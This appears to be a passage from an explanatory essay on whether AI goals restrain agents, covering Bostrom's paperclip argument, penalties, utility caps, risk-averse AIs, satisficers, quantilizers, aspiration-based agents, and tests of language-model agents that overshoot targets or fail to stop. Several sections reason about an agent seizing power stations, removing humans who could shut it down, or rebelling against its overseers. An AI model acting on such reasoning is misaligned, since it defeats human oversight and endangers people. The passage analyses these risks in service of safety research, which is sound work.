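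Porter also explains why people accept such numbers. Officials who face suspicion from outside turn to rules that others can check, because a rule leaves less room for favouritism. A king who promises each soldier a hide, the amount of land a family needs, has to trust a local official to judge that amount, and the official may favour his own relatives. If the king promises ten acres instead, anyone with a measuring chain can check the grant. Expert judgement of medical answers is also hard to check, since doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, and without written criteria a patient can't easily tell a careful verdict from a careless one.

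This protection matters less inside a small team whose members can question one another and easily keep the written reasons beside the total. It matters more when the people who bear the risk have no say in the design. Researchers could compare driving rewards with drunk teenagers because the designers had put numbers on progress and crashes. If the designers had relied on their own sense of safe driving, outsiders could not have calculated a break-even distance.

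## Does a goal that can be finished restrain the agent?

A yes-or-no goal seems safer than a graded objective because an agent can finish it. A factory manager who wants exactly one million paperclips can switch off the machines when she has them, but one who wants as many as possible always has a reason to keep them running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this advantage disappears if the agent maximises its probability of success.

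Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips because its objective sets no limit on their number. Asking for exactly one million would not make the AI stop if only the probability of success matters, because it can never be certain that it has made a million. It may have miscounted, its cameras may be faulty, or its memories may be false. Another count, better cameras, or a larger computer to look for mistakes would each make success slightly more probable, so carrying on always scores higher than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the same argument with ten paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, because the AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, to people's detriment.

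### When to stop counting

Suppose the agent has finished its run and estimates a 1% chance that it made too few paperclips. If it did, each recount has a 90% chance of detecting the shortage, and once the agent detects it, it makes the missing paperclips.

| Recount | Chance of a shortage beforehand | Gain in probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100 | 0.009 |
| Second | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
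| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| Fourth | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Fifth | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 |

The gain shrinks tenfold each time but never reaches zero, so an agent with no other concern keeps counting forever.

Now let success be worth 1 and let each recount cost $c$. The agent makes recount number $k$ only if

$$0.009 \times 0.1^{\,k-1} > c.$$

With a penalty of one millionth per recount, the agent recounts four times and stops. If the penalty is a million times smaller, it stops after ten recounts. Even a tiny penalty therefore ends the counting quickly, but a penalty of 0.01 would prevent even the first recount and leave a 1% chance of failure.

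The penalty for acting has to reflect what the agent uses. Recounting with the same cameras can't reveal a fault in the cameras. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of such a fault, installing new ones raises the probability of success by up to 0.0001. An agent that incurs a penalty of one millionth for any action, large or small, will install them, and may go on to build a second factory to inspect the first. The designer could penalize electricity use instead, but then the agent gains by running its checks on somebody else's computers. The penalty is also a proxy, and it can omit things the designer cares about.

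A deadline helps in a different way. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded. It still has every reason to check as thoroughly as it can before then.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's conclusion holds only if some doubt always remains, further action can reduce it, that action doesn't use up or endanger anything else in the objective, and the agent always takes the option with the highest expected score.

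People usually stop checking because the third premise is false for them. For example, someone who has locked her front door also wants to get to work, and checking the lock a tenth time would make her late. But giving an agent several goals doesn't guarantee that it will stop checking. If it wants a million paperclips and a clean floor, it can achieve both goals and then keep checking them.

Checking can also endanger the goal. Suppose that seizing a power station to run more counts carries a one-in-1,000 risk that people will shut the agent down and scrap its paperclips. After two or three recounts, the agent would lose far more by seizing the station than it could gain. This is a good reason to expect restraint from an agent that people can easily stop. But if the agent could overpower people, the same calculation favours removing the threat they pose first, even if its goal is only to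 make ten paperclips.

*Superintelligence 12* also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that people who fear AI takeover project a human drive for dominance onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right about that, but Bostrom's agent has no drive for dominance. It gathers resources because they make a correct count more likely. Pinker's point is stronger against the fourth premise, since a machine can be intelligent without being a maximiser.

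Trained systems need not maximise anything. The agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin was pursuing neither its goal nor its reward, and a language model may stop working simply because similar attempts in training ended at that point. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the best chance of success. It applies to a trained system only if training has made it behave like such an agent, as some training does to a degree. Otherwise, whether the system stops is an empirical question.

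### Limiting what success is worth

A designer could cap a maximiser's utility. For example, an outcome with $n$ paperclips could be worth $\min(n,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$, so that paperclips beyond the first million add nothing. The agent still prefers a 0.9999 chance of reaching the cap to a 0.999 chance, so it keeps checking that it has made a million.

Capping the goal does limit how much a long shot can be worth. Suppose the agent can have a million paperclips for certain or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten billion. Without a cap, the gamble is worth ten million on average, so the agent takes it. With a cap of one million, the gamble is worth only 1,000, so the agent takes the certain million. The cap also makes a small penalty for acting more effective, because removing a small remaining doubt about success can add only a small fraction of the maximum score. Without a cap, a large enough prize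 outweighs any fixed penalty.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for a smoother version, in which each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. If the AI's utility is the square root of the money it gets, for example, it would choose a certain $40, with a utility of 6.3, over a 50% chance of $100, with an expected utility of 5. The proposal is a second line of defence in case an AI has bad goals. If a guaranteed payment is worth 70% as much to the AI as a successful rebellion, and a failed rebellion is worth nothing, the AI rebels only if its chance of success is above 70%. If its utility instead rose in proportion to resources, and the payment were a millionth of what a rebellion could win, it would rebel at any chance of success above one in a million.

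This restrains the AI only if training produces the preference, the AI trusts people to pay, and it isn't very likely to win. Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI can still be useful if its goals are good. But an agent that applied the same caution to its owner's money would earn her less. Over 1,000 independent choices between $40 and a 50% chance of $100, it would earn $40,000, while an agent that took the gambles would earn about $50,000.

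### Plans that are good enough

A satisficer, which accepts the first option that is good enough, does have a point at which it stops searching. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing the paperclips:

| Plan | Chance of success | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Order them from a supplier | 0.96 | Yes |
| Make them and recount once | 0.999 | Yes |
| Seize every factory in the country | 0.9999 | Yes |

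The rule guarantees only a 0.95 chance of success, so it permits the extreme plan as well as the harmless ones. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, makes the same criticism of any rule that requires a total "at least" as large as some target, because the largest possible total also satisfies the rule.

The satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. The man selling his house in Simon's example got his offers from the market, but a planner generates its own options. If it starts with familiar plans, it will order from the supplier. If it runs a powerful optimiser and tests the plans that produces, the first one it considers may be the seizure, which it will accept. A designer who already has a good optimiser could easily build this second kind of satisficer by adding a pass mark at the end.

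In this example, the satisficer gives up at most about five percentage points of success. Raising the threshold to recover them can be dangerous, because only seizing factories meets a threshold of 0.9995. The designer can separately forbid seizing factories, but only if she anticipates that option.

### Sampling from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule in 2016 that limits extreme plans without requiring a list of them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivation with an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, works in four steps:

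1. The designer chooses a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the trading plans that human traders use.
2. The agent ranks the actions by its score.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, with the same relative frequencies as in $D$.

With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the traders. As $q$ falls towards zero, its choice approaches the best-scoring plan any of them would use.

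Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does, which the score may omit entirely. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$E_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{E_D[h]}{q}.$$

An agent that samples from the top 1% has an expected harm at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If one human plan in ten million causes a crash, at most one in 100,000 of the agent's plans does. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or how to measure it. It is also stricter than a small KL divergence, which allowed a policy to make a rare, overrated answer 1,000 times as likely.

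Subtracting the harm from the score gives a guarantee on true performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states it for the case where the omitted part can only make things worse. If the omitted harm averages at most $k$ under the base distribution, the agent's true performance is at least the average score of the actions it keeps, minus $k/q$. Here are the guarantees for an imaginary set of plans:

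| Fraction kept | Average score | Guarantee if $k = 0.1$ | Guarantee if $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Top 10% | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Top 1% | 40 | 30 | −10 |

If the human plans are very safe, the designer does best by keeping only the top 1%. If they are a little less safe, keeping only the top 1% could be worse than doing nothing, and she should keep the top 10%. Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right $q$ when the omitted part has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad.

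The guarantee fails if the omitted effects can also be enormously good. A few very beneficial human plans might then offset a few disastrous ones, making the average harmless, and the agent might keep the disastrous plans and discard the beneficial ones. Carey shows that only imitation has a guarantee in that case. If the omitted effects can be very good but only moderately bad, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

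A quantilizer's stopping point also comes from the people it samples. Suppose one paperclip worker in 1,000 recounts all night. These workers have the best chance of a correct total, so they all fall in the top 1% that the agent samples from. They make up a tenth of that group, so the agent recounts all night in one run out of ten. It never recounts forever, because no worker does. It also can't use a solution that nobody in the base distribution would try, which is a serious loss if the designer wanted new ideas.

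Applying the rule to many small decisions weakens its bound. Two decisions in a row can make a harmful pair of actions $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ times as likely, and after ten decisions the bound is useless. The agent could choose a whole plan at once instead, but SatisfIA points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so scanning them soon becomes impractical. One of the defenders of risk-averse AI, replying to a reader on Forethought's newsletter, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

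Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from true performance. In a driving task, the score was how far right the car was, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In a walking task, the score was forward lean, and the agent fell over. In video pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to avoid. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human attempts, drawn from 901 recordings of driving, 3,835 of walking and 380 of pinball.

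Quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agent at all three tasks. However, they did clearly better than imitation of all the attempts only in the walking task, and only when they used the top 1%. In the driving and pinball tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments support moving away from full maximisation better than they support quantilization in particular.

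### Aiming at a target instead of above it

The SatisfIA project removes an agent's incentive to do better than asked. Its simplest agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, called an aspiration, so an expected total above the target counts as a miss.

Let $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve. The agent can hit a target $E$ exactly when $V_{\min} \le E \le V_{\max}$. No policy can go outside this range, and to reach any point within it, the agent could follow the maximising policy with probability

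$$\lambda = \frac{E - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

and the minimising policy otherwise.

This proves that a solution exists, but SatisfIA warns that using it would be catastrophic. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. If the ice age gave 4°C and the greenhouse effect 64°C, a five-in-six chance of choosing the ice age would give an average of exactly 14°C.

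The project's own algorithm uses intermediate actions. It calculates the range of expected totals that each action leaves open, picks actions whose ranges allow the target, and adjusts the target after each step. In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. Walking to the market always works, while public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three or six apples. Suppose the target is four on average:

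| Journey | What it buys | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | Three apples 2/3 of the time, otherwise six | 3 or 6 apples |
| Public transport | Always six, if it arrives | 6 apples, or none 1/3 of the time |

Both meet the target exactly, though most people would prefer the first. Usually only one policy or a few maximise a score, but many meet a target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as lower variability or less disruption to its surroundings. SatisfIA treats this freedom as the main benefit of the approach. The other criteria must provide most of the safety, because the target alone permits both extreme methods and extreme results that cancel out.

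The guarantee requires an accurate model of the world and a decision rule that programmers write by hand. SatisfIA deliberately excludes systems in which one trained network makes the decisions, so it excludes today's language models when they are used alone. The designer also gives up any success beyond the target. A courier asked to deliver an average of 100 parcels will average 100 even if it could safely deliver 120.

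In the paperclip example, the target could be a probability of success between, say, 0.99 and 0.9995. The agent starts at 0.99 and can either stop there or recount once and reach 0.999. A second recount would take it past the limit. Of the rules so far, only this one discourages further checking without adding a penalty for it. But if the easiest plan already succeeds with probability 0.9999, the agent would have to fail on purpose now and then to stay in range. Extending the range to 1 prevents that, but also lets the agent recount forever.

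### An agent that is unsure what it should want

The factory manager could also tell the agent to stop, but that works only if the agent has a reason to obey. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine would have a reason to stop when told to, because the order is evidence about what people prefer.

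Suppose the agent is considering another round of checks and thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would value it at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. Going ahead without asking is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent asks first and she always answers correctly, it goes ahead only when the checks are worth having, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If she answers wrongly with probability $e$, asking is worth $6 - 10e$, and the agent should still ask unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

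The restraint weakens as the agent grows more confident. If it is 99% sure that she wants the checks, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth $9.9 - 10e$, so it does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than 1% of the time. That may be correct if the agent has good evidence, but it is dangerous if its confidence is mistaken. Asking also takes her time, and an agent that is never certain about paperclips may never be certain about her preferences either. It therefore needs a penalty for asking, just as it needed one for counting.

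Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to a score that someone has already written. Suppose a designer wrote a robot vacuum cleaner's score for flats with tiles and carpet, and the robot now encounters a silk rug. Her score is consistent with a true value of +1 for vacuuming the rug, or of −20 if the brushes would tear it. If the agent considers both equally likely, the expected value of vacuuming is −9.5, so it leaves the rug alone. If it gives damage only a 1% chance, the expected value is +0.79, so it vacuums. A more cautious version assumes the lowest value consistent with the score and leaves the rug alone in both cases, but it may refuse to clean any surface its designer hadn't foreseen.

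A robot that plans this way is safe only if the true objective is among its candidates. Carey describes the general aim as performing well on a class of plausible performance measures. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, raises the deeper difficulty that people may have several objectives that can't be reduced to one another. An agent studying the trustee who can't rank a hospice against a concert hall could then wait forever for evidence of a ranking she doesn't have.

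### Language models with a level to hold

Some goals set a level that the agent should hold. A body, for example, needs about the right amount of water, and drinking without limit is as dangerous as not drinking. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals over many steps. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test ten times per model for 100 steps.

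In the simplest test, a model had to keep one quantity near a target. At each step it saw the current level and chose how much to consume, then a random change moved the level up or down. The reward fell if the level moved too far from the target in either direction. When the level was too high, the right response was to consume nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this.

When they had to keep two independent quantities at target, both models often failed, usually after a period of correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini began consuming 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then increased this to 20, then 25, and was consuming 325 per step by step 99. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target of 100, while the other ended 3 above its target. In another run, the model did well for about 40 steps, then overconsumed and ended 227 above the target.

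In another test, the model had no target level to maintain. It divided up to ten units per step between two stocks, and each stock gave less additional reward as it grew, so balancing them was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still ended one such run with 125 units of one stock and 1,105 of the other.

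Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish the raw data but no overall failure rates, so these runs illustrate the failures without showing how common they are. Some runs succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in a separate account of the experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models usually don't recover once they start to fail.

The researchers compare this behaviour to a runaway maximiser. They hypothesise that training adds up separate rewards linearly, which makes concentrating on one of them look acceptable. But a model that consumed 325 units when it should have consumed none was lowering its reward, not maximising it. They also suggest that the models copy patterns from their own earlier actions. This fits the sequence 15, 20, 25 better, since a system trained to continue text may continue the series. The experiments are therefore weak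 evidence for Bostrom's maximiser, but they show that telling a model about a limit and rewarding it for respecting the limit doesn't ensure that it will. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes companion tests in grid worlds, which could show whether other kinds of agent fail in the same way.

### How working agents decide that they have finished

Today's agents often decide when a task is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out its requests. Several of them treat the task as finished when the model writes an answer without asking to use another tool. Others give the model a command for ending the task. Many also limit the number of turns, but reaching that limit does not show that the task is complete. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an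 agent without an effective limit on turns, time or spending can keep calling models and tools in an endless loop.

*SimulCost* (2026) provides evidence that models keep trying to improve a result that is already good enough. It tests whether models can find settings for physics simulations that are accurate enough for the result to settle, while using little computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although the instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. In other cases, models stopped too soon because they treated a settled result as the only sign of success, and they missed physical anomalies or solutions that needed less computation.

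*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested a related ability, recognising when not to start a task. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each pair containing one version the agent should carry out and one it should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the right choice was to act. The gap suggests that models are better at completing tasks than at recognising when to leave them alone, though it doesn't show that they keep working after they have finished.

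Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily help. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that choose between "finish" and "verify" when an agent asks to end its task, and found that they raised costs without improving success. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) instead leaves the final decision to an ordinary program, not a language model. The agent has to submit a certificate, which the program compares with a list of the task's requirements and a record of what the agent did. The agent may stop if every requirement has supporting evidence. The test gives a definite yes or no that further checking can't improve, but someone has to write the requirements, and if she leaves one out, the agent can pass with the job unfinished.
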